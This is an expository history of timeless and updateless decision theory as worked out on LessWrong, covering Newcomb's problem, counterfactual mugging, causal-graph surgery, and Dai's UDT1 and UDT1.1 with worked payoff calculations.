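# Timeless and updateless decision theory: the LessWrong work of 2009–2013

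## Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and self-modifying AI, to July 2009

Timeless decision theory (TDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT) are accounts of how a rational agent should choose when other agents can predict or copy its reasoning. Contributors to LessWrong, a discussion forum that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009, worked on both over the following four years. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), proposed TDT, and Wei Dai, a cryptographer, proposed UDT. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published a successor to both, called functional decision theory.

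Decision theory studies which option an agent should take, given what it believes and wants. The usual answer is the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability if the agent takes that option. Philosophers disagree about which probability to use when an act is a sign of a good outcome but doesn't cause it. The disagreement goes back to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about two boxes.

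### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a physicist, devised the puzzle in 1960 and discussed it with friends, including the philosopher Robert Nozick, who published it in 1969. In the version that LessWrong adopted from Yudkowsky's earlier post *Newcomb’s Problem and Regret of Rationality*, a superintelligence called Omega sets two boxes in front of you and flies away. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take both boxes or only box B. Omega has put the million in box B if and only if it predicted that you would take only box B, and it has been right on all 100 observed occasions.

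| | Omega predicted one box | Omega predicted two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking only box B. Omega has already gone, and nothing you do now can change what is in box B. Philosophers call this dominance reasoning, in which you choose one act over another because it does better in every possible state of the world and your choice cannot affect which state holds. The argument for taking only box B is that everyone who did so went home with $1,000,000, while everyone who took both boxes went home with $1,000.

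Newcomb himself favoured taking one box. Benford (2010), who had written several papers with him, recalled his reason: "why fight a God-like being?" But in the PhilPapers survey of philosophers, 61% of the respondents who specialised in decision theory chose both boxes and 26% chose one, according to the LessWrong post *Newcomb's Problem*.

Each answer has a formal rule behind it. Evidential decision theory (EDT) treats the choice of an act as evidence, and weighs each outcome by its probability given that evidence. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only what the act can physically influence and holds everything else fixed. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, writes the two rules so that they differ by a single mark:

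EDT: EU(a) = Σₓ u(x) · P(x | a)

CDT: EU(a) = Σₓ u(x) · P(x | â)

Here a is an act, x ranges over the possible outcomes, and u(x) is the value the agent places on x. The hat on â marks an act set by an imagined intervention, independently of whatever in the agent's character or past would normally lead to it. P(x | â) therefore reflects only what the act causes, while P(x | a) also reflects what the act is evidence of.

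Suppose Omega is right with probability p whichever choice the agent makes, and let dollars stand for utility. For an EDT agent, taking only box B is worth 1,000,000p. Taking both boxes is worth 1,000p + 1,001,000(1 − p), which simplifies to 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p. The agent therefore takes one box when 2,000,000p exceeds 1,001,000, which means p is above 0.5005. A judge of character only slightly better than chance would be enough. At 90% accuracy, taking one box is worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000.

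A CDT agent instead uses its probability q that box B is already full, which its choice cannot change. Taking only box B is worth $1,000,000q and taking both is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever q is.

Defenders of CDT know that their agent ends up poorer. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who set out the distinction between the two rules in 1978, answered that a predictor who richly rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich, and that this has no bearing on what is rational. James Joyce, another defender, imagined a two-boxer named Rachel who admits wishing she were the one-boxing type. On Joyce's account, she envies the options that such people face, but she was right to take the thousand given her own options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a compromise on which it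 is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box ahead of time, although the act of one-boxing remains irrational.

### Where EDT goes wrong

If Newcomb's problem were the only test, EDT would look like the better rule for anyone who wants the money. Nozick's paper already contained cases that count against it. Philosophers know this family as Solomon's problem, after a story about King Solomon in Gibbard and Harper's article. Yudkowsky retells it with chewing gum. A study finds that 90% of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before the age of fifty, against 10% of those who do not. Then a second study finds that most chewers carry a gene, CGTA, and breaks down the deaths accordingly:

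| | Chew gum | Don't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| CGTA present | 89% die | 99% die |
| CGTA absent | 8% die | 11% die |

Chewing gum lowers the death rate in both rows. Chewers die more often overall because the gene causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Most people conclude that they should chew. The two invented studies are slightly inconsistent, since no weighted average of 89% and 8% is 90%, but the argument doesn't depend on this.

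A CDT agent also concludes that it should chew the gum. It uses the population rate as its probability of having the gene, whichever act it considers. If half the population are carriers, it expects a 48.5% risk from chewing and 55% from abstaining. An EDT agent first treats its choice as evidence about its genes. If 95% of chewers and 5% of abstainers are carriers, it expects a risk of about 85% from chewing and 15% from abstaining. It therefore abstains, even though chewing would have lowered its risk.

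In the 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells defended EDT with the "tickle defense". An agent that notices its craving for gum has already learned what it can about its genes, so chewing adds no further bad news and the agent may as well chew. Eells proposed that agents too poor at introspection to notice a craving could treat a tentative decision as the evidence and then reconsider. But he concluded that an EDT agent reasoning this way would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so it would miss out on the million.

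Nozick had challenged one-boxers to say what separates Newcomb's problem from the gum problem, since in both the dominant act is a sign of a bad state that it does not cause. Yudkowsky proposed looking at what an agent would bind itself to do in advance. A CDT agent that could make an unbreakable vow before Omega's prediction would vow to take one box, because the vow would cause Omega to fill box B. The same agent would have no reason to vow not to chew gum, because that vow would not change the state that chewing gum is a sign of.

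An EDT agent can also commit to one choice in advance and then make another. In a case Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, a drug trial gives each subject one of two sodas at random. The first creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and comes with a million-dollar reward after the trial. The second creates a desire for vanilla and comes with no reward. Anyone who eats vanilla collects $1,000. Of past subjects who chose chocolate, 90% had drunk the first soda, and of those who chose vanilla, 90% had drunk the second. When choosing after the soda, an EDT agent values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, so it eats chocolate. If it commits before the sodas are handed out, its choice is no longer evidence about which soda it will get. Chocolate is then worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000, so it commits to vanilla. Yudkowsky tried both this puzzle and Newcomb's problem on four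 friends who had not heard of Newcomb's problem. All four chose vanilla. In Newcomb's problem, three took one box and the fourth took both, as CDT would. Four friends are too few to prove much, but the three one-boxers' answers match neither theory and do match what an agent would want to commit to beforehand.

### Programs that can rewrite themselves

The hitchhiker puzzle named after the philosopher Derek Parfit shows the same gap without superintelligences. You are dying of thirst in the desert when a driver stops and offers you a lift if you will pay $100 on reaching town. The driver is perfectly selfish and very good at reading faces. You are selfish too. If you follow CDT, you will have no reason to pay once you are in town, because the rescue will already have happened. You can foresee this, so your "yes" is a lie, the driver sees it on your face, and you are left to die. EDT does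 no better, because once you are in town you already know you have survived, so paying would not be evidence of anything good and would only leave you $100 poorer.

A person might get round this with a contract or a well-trained sense of honour. A program with access to its own source code can change the code. Suppose a program follows CDT and expects to meet Omega next week. Rewriting itself today to take only one box would cause Omega to predict that choice and fill box B. Keeping the old code leads to $1,000 and the rewrite leads to $1,000,000, so by CDT's own standard the program should stop following CDT, at least for problems of this kind. Someone who builds an AI to follow CDT therefore cannot count on it to keep doing so. This was reason enough for Yudkowsky, whose institute existed to work out how to build such machines safely, to look for another theory.

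He called the missing property reflective consistency. An agent has it if it would never want to change its decision rule, even if it could. Relying on an agent to fix its own rule is worse than giving it a good one from the start, because the fix may come too late. A CDT program that learns of the boxes only after Omega has made its prediction has no reason, by its own rule, to change, so it takes both.

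The standard is too strict if it applies to every problem. Yudkowsky's own counterexample is a superintelligence that will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order, without thinking about consequences. Any sensible agent would rewrite itself to choose alphabetically, but this doesn't show that its earlier way of deciding was flawed. He therefore confined the test to problems in which the payoff depends only on what the agent chooses, or would choose, and not on anything else about how its mind works. The usual version of Newcomb's problem meets this condition. Nozick's original did not quite meet it, because his predictor left box B empty for anyone it expected to decide by flipping a coin. A defender of CDT can ask for a narrower test, in which only acts already performed may affect the payoff, and Yudkowsky agrees that no agent outperforms a CDT agent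 on such problems. Much of the dispute is over whether a fair test can let the payoff depend on what an agent is going to do.

### Precursors

Several people were working toward a third theory before LessWrong existed. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* traces Dai's part to a January 1999 mailing-list message. In *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, Dai (2006) asked what an ideal decision maker would do if it thought of itself as a piece of mathematics. It would find every larger mathematical structure that contains it, decide which of those it cares about, deduce the consequences of each option in each one, and take the option whose whole set of consequences it likes best. Dai offered this as the ideal for an AI to strive for. He added that such an agent could not work out its own decision before making it, because otherwise one could build an AI that predicts its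 own decision and does the opposite.

In *Good and Real*, published that May, the computer scientist Gary Drescher argued that it can be rational to act for the sake of something your act does not cause, provided the two stand in what he called a "subjunctive means-end relation". He applied the idea to Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Clark (2006), in a review also titled *Good and Real*, admitted that the argument was not yet intuitive to him after a first reading.

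In May 2007 the philosopher Kenny Easwaran described on a blog the ideas of Joshua Von Korff, a physics student at Berkeley. Von Korff's agent chooses the plan for all its future decisions that has the highest expected utility now, and then sticks to it. It takes one box in Newcomb's problem and smokes in the tobacco version of the gum problem. Its choice is odder when, each day on the road, it meets either a beggar, to whom it may give a penny, or a god, who gives it a gold coin only if it would have given the beggar a penny. It gives the beggar the penny for the sake of the coin it would have received had it met the god instead.

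### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov posted a sharper version of this to LessWrong on 19 March 2009. In Nesov (2009), *Counterfactual Mugging*, Omega tells you that it has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks you for $100. Had the coin come up heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, but only if it predicted that you would pay on tails. Omega is honest, you will never meet it again, and nothing else depends on what you do.

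Before the toss the sum is easy. An agent that would pay loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 half the time:

0.5 × (−$100) + 0.5 × $10,000 = $4,950

An agent that would refuse gets nothing either way. Once the coin has landed tails, paying looks absurd, because the $10,000 was available only on heads and handing over $100 now just leaves you $100 poorer. Someone who knew of the game in advance could sign a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if they refused to pay, and hardly anyone disputes that this would be wise. Nesov ruled this out by having you learn of the game only after the coin has landed.

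According to LessWrong's reference page on the problem, an agent following either standard theory refuses to pay. A CDT agent sees that paying cannot affect a prize it has already missed. An EDT agent has already updated on tails, so paying is not evidence of any money to come. The slogan that one-boxers had used so successfully is of little help either, because the one-boxer in Newcomb's problem leaves with the million, while a person who gives Omega the $100 always leaves poorer than one who refuses. Nesov asked whether giving up the money could count as "winning" at all.

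Commenters under the post argued that it could. One imagined Omega telling you that you would have had $10,000, except that it simulated you on tails and you refused to pay. You would then wish you were the sort of person who pays, and you cannot be that sort of person on heads unless you also pay on tails. Another reader objected that this assumes even odds, but the coin has already landed and you have lost.

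Another objection involved "No-mega", a being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If both kinds of being might exist, the objection went, there is no reason to prepare for one rather than the other. But suppose you will meet No-mega with probability r and Omega otherwise. Being a payer is then worth $4,950(1 − r) and being a refuser is worth $10,000r, so paying is the better disposition as long as r is below about 33%. In Nesov's story, you know that you are talking to Omega and have no particular reason to expect No-mega, so the possibility of meeting No-mega is a weak reason to keep the $100.

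On 20 July 2009 Yudkowsky told LessWrong that he had a theory, TDT, which handled Newcomb's problem, Parfit's hitchhiker and the Prisoner's Dilemma between two agents who reason alike. He had not published it, and said that a proper account would take a long series of posts. He instead posted a list of problems TDT could not solve, because a participant in SIAI's summer programme had asked for a piece of research that someone else could take on.

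One problem came from the economist Robin Hanson. Ten selfish agents divide a pie by majority vote, and six of them agree to take a sixth each. Two of the six then offer an eighth each to the four who have nothing, and keep a quarter each. All six members of the new majority gain, but another majority can undo that bargain in the same way, so no division is safe. Another problem concerned agents whose choices depend on each other's. TDT worked when the other party's behaviour depended only on your choice, as Omega's does, or when the two sides were symmetrical. But if I will cooperate only if you would cooperate if and only if I do, and you reason the same way about me, the conditions nest without end. Yudkowsky did not know how to resolve this outside the symmetrical case.

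The list also included Nesov's coin, with the stakes raised to $1,000 and $1,000,000. Yudkowsky had no doubt that the agent should pay. An agent that expected such offers would rewrite itself to pay, so only paying is reflectively consistent. But by the time Omega asks, the agent knows how the coin fell, and TDT takes that knowledge into account. Yudkowsky wanted to decide as if he did not yet know the result, then act on that decision even though he did, but he had no general algorithm for doing so.

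## Timeless decision theory, August 2009 to 2010

In his July list, Yudkowsky asked readers to fill the gaps in a theory they had never seen. Dai compared this to Einstein asking for help with the temperature of black holes before publishing general relativity. Yudkowsky had said he would not prioritize writing up the theory unless someone let him do it as a PhD thesis. In August, Dai posted *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which begins by noting that there was "little hope" of seeing TDT soon and sets out the alternative that became UDT. After learning that TDT mostly concerned uncertainty about the results of computations, Dai asked why Yudkowsky hadn't said so earlier and saved people a lot of guessing.

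Yudkowsky answered on 19 August 2009 with *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. He called it a list of starting ideas that someone with the right background could use to rebuild the theory, and thought a real explanation would take a short book. SIAI published his long paper on the theory in 2010.

The August post summarizes TDT in one instruction: "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement". That output includes what the same computation does everywhere else it runs, including in simulations of you. Yudkowsky used causal graphs to state the theory precisely.

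### Causal graphs and two calculators

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed causal graphs to reason about causes and probabilities together. Each variable is a node, with arrows running to it from its direct causes, and its value depends only on those causes and a random factor of its own. In one of Pearl's examples, the season affects both whether it rains and whether a garden sprinkler is on. Someone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that it is probably the dry season, so rain is less likely. But if they already know the season, the sprinkler gives them no further information about rain, because the season "screens off" the sprinkler from the rain.

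If you switch the sprinkler on yourself, you work out the effects by cutting the arrow from the season to the sprinkler, setting the sprinkler to "on" and following the remaining arrows. The path gets wet, but you learn nothing about the season. This operation is called surgery, and the hat on â in the formula for CDT denotes it.

Yudkowsky found a case that such graphs get wrong. Two calculators are about to compute 678 × 987. You know their complete physical state, down to the circuits and the keys already pressed, but you haven't done the multiplication. You have observed every physical cause of the two displays, so by the screening-off rule your remaining uncertainty about one display should be independent of your uncertainty about the other. Yet if the first calculator shows 669,186, you will be nearly certain that the second does too.

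The August post compares a similar pair of calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, with two envelopes that someone on Earth has sent to the two planets. Opening one envelope can tell you what is in the other, but only because you didn't see the person fill them. With the calculators, you don't know the answer to a sum, but no physical event is hidden from you. This kind of ignorance is called logical uncertainty.

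Yudkowsky's remedy was to add a node for the unknown product, with an arrow to each display. The node behaves like a common cause in the probability calculations, though he didn't mean that arithmetic physically acts on the circuits. If three slightly unreliable calculators multiplied 123 by 456, and two showed 56,088 while the third showed 56,086, you would believe the two that agreed, just as you would with three thermometers in one room. A reasoner with unlimited computing power wouldn't need the node because it would already know the product, but any real agent does. While an agent is deciding, the computation that matters most to it is its own, which it hasn't finished.

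### Setting the output of one's own computation

An agent's decision is also the result of a computation. The agent may know its source code and everything it remembers and still not know what it will choose until it finishes choosing. So the graph gets a node for the output of the decision computation, with arrows to the agent's physical act and to anything else that runs or accurately predicts the same computation.

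A TDT agent first takes into account what it knows about the initial state of that computation, including what it knows of its own character and cravings. This screens off the earlier causes that shaped the agent. Then, for each act it might take, it performs surgery on the logical node by setting the output to that act, and follows the arrows to see what would happen. A CDT agent performs the surgery further downstream, on the physical act alone.

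In the August post, Yudkowsky wrote the rule as:

argmax[A ∈ Actions] Σ[O ∈ Outcomes] Utility(O) · P(this computation yields A □→ O | rest of universe)

A is an act, O is an outcome, and Utility(O) is the value the agent places on that outcome. The symbol □→ means "if this were so, that would follow". The term after the vertical bar is what the agent knows about everything else. Given that knowledge, P is the probability of O after surgery has set the output of "this computation" to A. The sum is the expected utility of A, and argmax selects the A with the largest sum.

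"This computation" means the formula itself. Yudkowsky borrowed the technique from the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how to construct a formula that refers to itself. The agent only has to suppose each possible answer in turn and compare the results. It doesn't need to know the formula's answer before computing it, so the self-reference doesn't cause an endless loop.

All but one of those suppositions are impossible. If the code is deterministic and returns "one box", then its returning "two boxes" is as impossible as 678 × 987 equaling 5. Such a supposition is called a logical counterfactual. TDT handles it by changing the value at one node and leaving everything that isn't downstream of it unchanged.

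Yudkowsky thought this reconciled choice with determinism. Your genes and upbringing settle which person makes the decision, but what that person decides is still up to you. He also thought it corrected a mistake in CDT's forecasts. Suppose half of Omega's past visitors took one box, and a CDT agent applies that base rate to itself. It expects $501,000 from taking both boxes, then finds box B empty. But the criticism applies only to agents that know little about themselves. A CDT agent that knew it would take both boxes would expect box B to be empty, and would still take both.

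### Boxes, gum and prisoners

In Newcomb's problem, Omega's prediction is downstream of the decision node, because Omega predicts by working out what the agent's reasoning will produce. Suppose Omega is right 99% of the time. Setting the output to "one box" gives box B a 99% chance of holding $1,000,000, for an expected value of $990,000. Setting it to "two boxes" lowers that chance to 1%, for an expected value of $11,000 (0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000), so TDT takes one box.

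EDT produces the same two figures, but the theories disagree if the predictor uses a different method. Omega might, for example, ignore everyone's reasoning and base its prediction on a birthmark that most one-boxers happen to have. The agent's decision has no effect on its birthmark, so surgery leaves the contents of box B unchanged and TDT takes both boxes. An EDT agent that hadn't seen whether it had the birthmark would still take only box B.

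The gum problem has the same structure as the birthmark problem. The gene affects which computation the agent runs, but the computation's output can't change the gene. If the agent notices a craving and concludes that it is 95% likely to be a carrier, the death rates given earlier put its risk of death at about 85% if it chews and about 95% if it doesn't, so it chews. An agent with no craving would think it less likely that it carries the gene, but would also chew.

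So far this resembles Eells's tickle defense. But Eells's agent takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because it thinks that knowing its own inclinations screens off its choice from the prediction. A TDT agent doesn't draw that conclusion because, as the calculators show, you can know everything about how a computation starts and still not know its result, and Omega's prediction depends on the result.

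Yudkowsky also listed mutual cooperation in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma among the paper's results, though he gave it no section of its own. The calculation is short. Take these payoffs, with your own first:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| You defect | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

A CDT agent that thinks the other player will cooperate with probability q expects 5q from cooperating and 5q + 1 from defecting. It therefore defects, and two such agents get 1 each. If two TDT agents know that they are running the same computation, each models both moves as effects of one logical node. Setting that node to "cooperate" yields 5 for each agent and setting it to "defect" yields 1, so both cooperate, even if neither cares about the other or has promised to cooperate.

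This doesn't make a TDT agent cooperate with everyone. Suppose the other player runs your computation with probability r, and otherwise its move has nothing to do with yours. Cooperating raises your payoff by 4 in the first case and lowers it by 1 in the second, whichever move the other player makes. Cooperation is therefore worth it when 4r is greater than 1 − r, or when r is above one fifth. A TDT agent defects against an opponent that is certain to defect regardless.

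### Which problems count as fair

Yudkowsky claimed in August that TDT gives the winning answer in 95% of the Newcomb-like problems he had seen in the literature, including Parfit's hitchhiker, where the driver's reading of your face takes the place of Omega's prediction. But no theory can win on every problem, since anyone can invent a being that punishes agents for using that theory. Yudkowsky therefore limited the claim to what he called decision-determined problems, in which the algorithm behind a decision makes no difference to the payoff. His test of reflective consistency was limited to the same problems.

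This gave him an answer to Gibbard and Harper's charge that Omega rewards irrationality. Omega pays anyone it expects to take only box B, whether they decide by TDT, EDT or superstition, so it isn't paying people for reasoning badly. CDT agents miss the million dollars only because their rule tells them to take both boxes.

A defender of CDT can accept all of this and still side with Joyce's two-boxer, Rachel. The reply to Gibbard and Harper shows that Omega doesn't discriminate between theories, but it shows that Rachel should leave the thousand behind only if one already agrees to judge a way of deciding by how well the agents who use it do. Yudkowsky did judge theories that way. He scolded philosophers who settle what is "reasonable" by intuition when they could look at which agents get the money and then work out how to do it systematically.

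### Dai submits a program

Dai applied that standard to TDT within hours, in the comments under *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*. In his example, Omega has two AIs that run TDT and invites you to submit a third. It shows your program's source code to the other two, then picks two of the three at random to play a single Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs above. Neither player knows which opponent it faces. You want your program to score well.

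If you submit a program that runs CDT, each of Omega's AIs reasons that its opponent is equally likely to be the other TDT program or yours. If it cooperates, the other TDT program will also cooperate and yours will defect, so it expects 5/2 + 0/2 = 2.5. If it defects, it gets 1 against either opponent. So it cooperates, and your program, when it plays, defects and collects 6. If you had submitted a TDT program, everyone would have cooperated and yours would have scored 5.

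So you should submit CDT, even if you run TDT yourself. Dai also argued that if you had to play in person and could rewrite yourself first, you would rewrite yourself into something that defects. He took this as proof that TDT isn't reflectively consistent, though Yudkowsky had designed it to be.

Yudkowsky thought the game fell outside the class his claim covered. Omega's AIs respond to how your program's move depends on theirs, and not just to the move. A CDT program can defect while they cooperate, but if a TDT program defected, they would too. The two algorithms therefore face different payoffs for the same act. This reading of the restriction is sound, but it excludes some of the simplest games between agents that can inspect and copy one another, and TDT was supposed to be the theory for such agents.

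He also questioned whether the TDT programs would allow this. They could decide to defect whenever someone submits a CDT program, which would cut its score to 1 and make a TDT program the better entry. Carrying out this threat would also lower each TDT program's score, from an expected 2.5 to 1. Dai doubted that the threat would be credible in a game where most entrants were known to have been CDT agents from the start. Yudkowsky admitted that he had no account of who "acts first" in such a negotiation.

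His other objection was that the real decision to defect is made by whoever submits the CDT program, who has already predicted how the TDT programs will respond and chosen to exploit them. If the submitter's reasoning is good, other submitters will find it too, and there will be no cooperators left to exploit. He compared the CDT program to a piece of cardboard with "D" written on it, which will sometimes beat a TDT agent but isn't smarter for doing so. He was uneasy about the comparison, because by his own standards a piece of cardboard marked "only take box B" really is smarter than a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem.

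Another commenter gave a version of the problem with no submitter. In a large population of TDT agents, a child called Bob is born with a random mutation that makes him follow CDT. He plays Prisoner's Dilemmas against neighbours who can't tell him from anyone else. Nobody chose Bob's algorithm, so there is no hidden decision to trace back, yet he still does better than his neighbours. Under Dai's payoffs, if a fraction r of the population runs TDT and cooperates, each TDT agent averages 5r and each Bob averages 5r + 1. The TDT agents go on cooperating until their share falls to one fifth. If the better scorers have more children, the Bobs will multiply until cooperation collapses and everyone gets 1.

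The argument over who acts first led Dai to suggest that the order depends on who can simulate whom. If A can simulate B but B can't simulate A, B in effect decides first, and A has to take B's decision as given. In the game of Chicken, where two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses, this favours the driver who is too simple to model the other. That driver can commit to going straight and leave the better predictor to swerve. Dai found such "stupid winners" troubling. It was central to Yudkowsky's view that more knowledge or computing power should never harm a rational agent, so he denied that anyone had shown that TDT produces them. He argued that if both players want to go first, probably neither does. He mentioned randomised strategies as a possible solution but had not worked on them.

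### What the 2010 paper left out

The longer paper didn't settle these disputes. Yudkowsky described the procedure in words and diagrams and postponed the formal algorithm. He also left open how an agent should find out which computations are correlated with its own. This is easy for two calculators with the same keys pressed, but harder for a stranger who has read the same books on decision theory as you, or an opponent who reasons about your code in general terms without running it. With Dai's payoffs, the choice depends on whether r is above one fifth, and TDT has no method for estimating r. The graph must also be free of loops, so it doesn't directly cover two agents whose choices each depend on the other's.

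Yudkowsky defended TDT in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* by arguing that CDT is worse off. CDT's proponents assume that the agent already has the right counterfactual probabilities, while TDT gives at least a partial account of where they come from. Philosophers' puzzles also specify what depends on what. The comparison is slightly too favourable to TDT, because an agent that is unsure whether gum causes abscesses can run a trial in which it assigns people to chew or not, but no one can run a trial in which 678 × 987 comes out differently.

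Drescher proposed metacircular decision theory as another way to work out what an act would lead to. According to Yudkowsky's summary in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory*, the agent uses its own inference system to derive what each action implies about the world, then takes the action whose implications it most prefers.

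## Updateless decision theory and agents that search for proofs, August 2009 to 2012

Dai came to the problem from his old question about a decision maker that thinks of itself as a piece of mathematics. If every mathematical structure exists, he reasoned, the consequences of a choice can only be logical consequences. *Towards a New Decision Theory*, which he posted on 13 August 2009, turns this reasoning into a design for an AI. Yudkowsky recognised the main idea of TDT in it and congratulated him, then did so again when he noticed that the design also solved counterfactual mugging, one of the problems on his July list.

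### An agent that keeps its starting beliefs

Dai's AI has source code S and a string of data X, which holds all its memories and sensory input. It has to return an output Y. Any program that runs S on X will receive Y, so the choice of Y affects how each of those programs continues. It also affects programs that run different code with the same output as S, as a good predictor might. Dai treated the physical universe as a program of this kind. An AI that doesn't know which universe it is in has a list of candidates, P₁, P₂ and so on. It cares about how all of them run, and weights each by how likely it seemed at the start.

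Dai later called this first version UDT1. Tyrrell McAllister, another LessWrong contributor, restated it in tidier notation. For McAllister, in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, E is a list that gives one possible history for each program, and U(E) is the value the agent places on that list. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y on input X. The expected utility of Y is then:

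EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

The agent returns the Y with the highest total. Dai called M the "mathematical intuition" and didn't specify how it works. M has to estimate the logical consequences of an output, and nobody had a general method for that. Dai also left open how to translate human preferences into preferences about programs.

An ordinary Bayesian agent responds to new data by ruling out the possibilities that conflict with it and scaling up the rest. UDT1 instead keeps every program at its original weight, whatever the input X is. Programs that the output can't affect add the same amount to every option, so they don't affect the comparison.

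The agent can still learn, as Dai showed with an urn of five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it earns the best average score by matching the true frequencies. Its output on the input "one red ball so far" matters only in runs that begin with a red ball. In those runs, four of the nine remaining balls are red, so the best output is 4/9, the same answer a Bayesian would get by updating.

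### Paying Omega

The two methods disagree about counterfactual mugging. Dai wrote the problem as a short program that starts the AI with $100. (He had Omega ask for money on heads, but the labels here follow Nesov's.) On tails, the program runs S and deducts $100 if S pays. On heads, it runs Omega's predictor, which works out what S would do on tails, and adds $10,000 if the answer is "pay". With a perfect predictor, the final balances are:

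| | Tails | Heads | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $10,100 | $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | $100 |

The AI learns that the coin fell tails, but heads keeps its weight of one half, so it pays. The predictor doesn't have to be very good. If it is right with probability p whichever way the AI would answer, then:

Pay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000p) = 50 + 5,000p

Refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (100 + 10,000(1 − p)) = 5,100 − 5,000p

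Paying is better when 10,000p exceeds 5,050, which means p is above 50.5%.

A TDT agent takes the result of the toss into account, so it compares a balance of $0 with one of $100 and refuses. Before the toss, the same agent would have compared $5,050 with $100. Nesov concluded that TDT agents would rewrite themselves to be more like UDT agents, for the same reason CDT agents would rewrite themselves to take one box.

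Dai credited Nesov with the idea of not updating. Nesov called it "rather vacuous", because an agent that picks the best strategy from the outset is reflectively consistent almost by definition, and this doesn't tell anyone how to find the strategy. Drescher said in the discussion that *Good and Real* contains a similar case, in which an agent should leave the thousand dollars even though the large box is empty. He thought Nesov's version made the point more clearly.

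Yudkowsky thought that people might have to accept Dai's theory unless someone found a simpler algorithm that also paid Omega, but he called it "a huge bullet to bite even by my standards". His example was a coin toss that decides how many copies of you will exist. On tails there is one, in a red room. On heads there is one in a red room and an astronomical number in green rooms. A UDT1 agent that wakes up in a red room still bets as if heads and tails were equally likely, because its output on the input "red" controls exactly one copy in either case, and each case has a weight of one half. Someone who updated on seeing red could conclude that the coin almost certainly fell tails, since on heads nearly all the copies would see green.

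### The rival predictor

An updateless agent's answer to Omega also determines what it would get from No-mega, the being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. Even after Omega has appeared, the agent still uses the prior probability it gave No-mega, so paying is best only if that probability is below the earlier threshold of about 33% (4,950 / 14,950). If it is 40%, paying is worth $2,970 and refusing is worth $4,000. The agent should then refuse, even though it is talking to Omega and may be certain that No-mega doesn't exist. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* asked, "why are you using your old prior instead of your current posterior?" A defender of UDT can answer that the policy chosen from the old prior does best on average, as judged by that prior, but this is a reason to pay only if the prior was sensible.

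The objection shows that what an agent should do under UDT depends on starting beliefs that UDT doesn't supply. It doesn't show that agents should refuse Omega, since few people would start with a one-in-three expectation of meeting No-mega. A commenter on Dai's post described the probabilities as "timestamped" to what the agent's creator believed when creating it. If the creator gives too much weight to beings like No-mega, later evidence that there are none won't correct the mistake. The agent can avoid the loss only if No-mega's prediction concerns a different input from the one the agent received, because the agent can respond differently to different inputs.

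### Two copies and one policy

In February 2010 Dai reported a bug in his theory. In his example, Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its number and must choose A or B without talking to the other. Each gets $10 if they choose differently, and nothing otherwise.

UDT1 evaluates outputs for one input at a time, so copy 1 has to work out what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If each choice instead implies that copy 2 makes the opposite one, both options are worth $10, so copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A, and then both lose.

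Dai's repair, UDT1.1, chooses a policy f, which assigns an output to every possible input. In McAllister's notation:

EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) · U(E)

The agent finds the best policy f before it looks at its input, then returns f's output for that input. Of the four policies in this game, the two that give both copies the same letter earn nothing, and the other two earn $10 each. The copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way. If they choose "A for 1, B for 2", copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both win. Comparing policies takes more computation, since an agent with ten possible inputs and two outputs has 1,024 of them to compare.

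Some readers thought UDT1 had never needed repair, because anyone can match 1 with A and 2 with B. Dai replied that he wanted an algorithm that would solve this problem and every other it might face. McAllister had a better objection. Dai had considered only two possibilities, that the copies' choices match or that they differ. But copy 1 might be certain, from its mathematical intuition, that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, while copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A. Copy 1 then chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, so both beliefs are correct and UDT1 agents can win.

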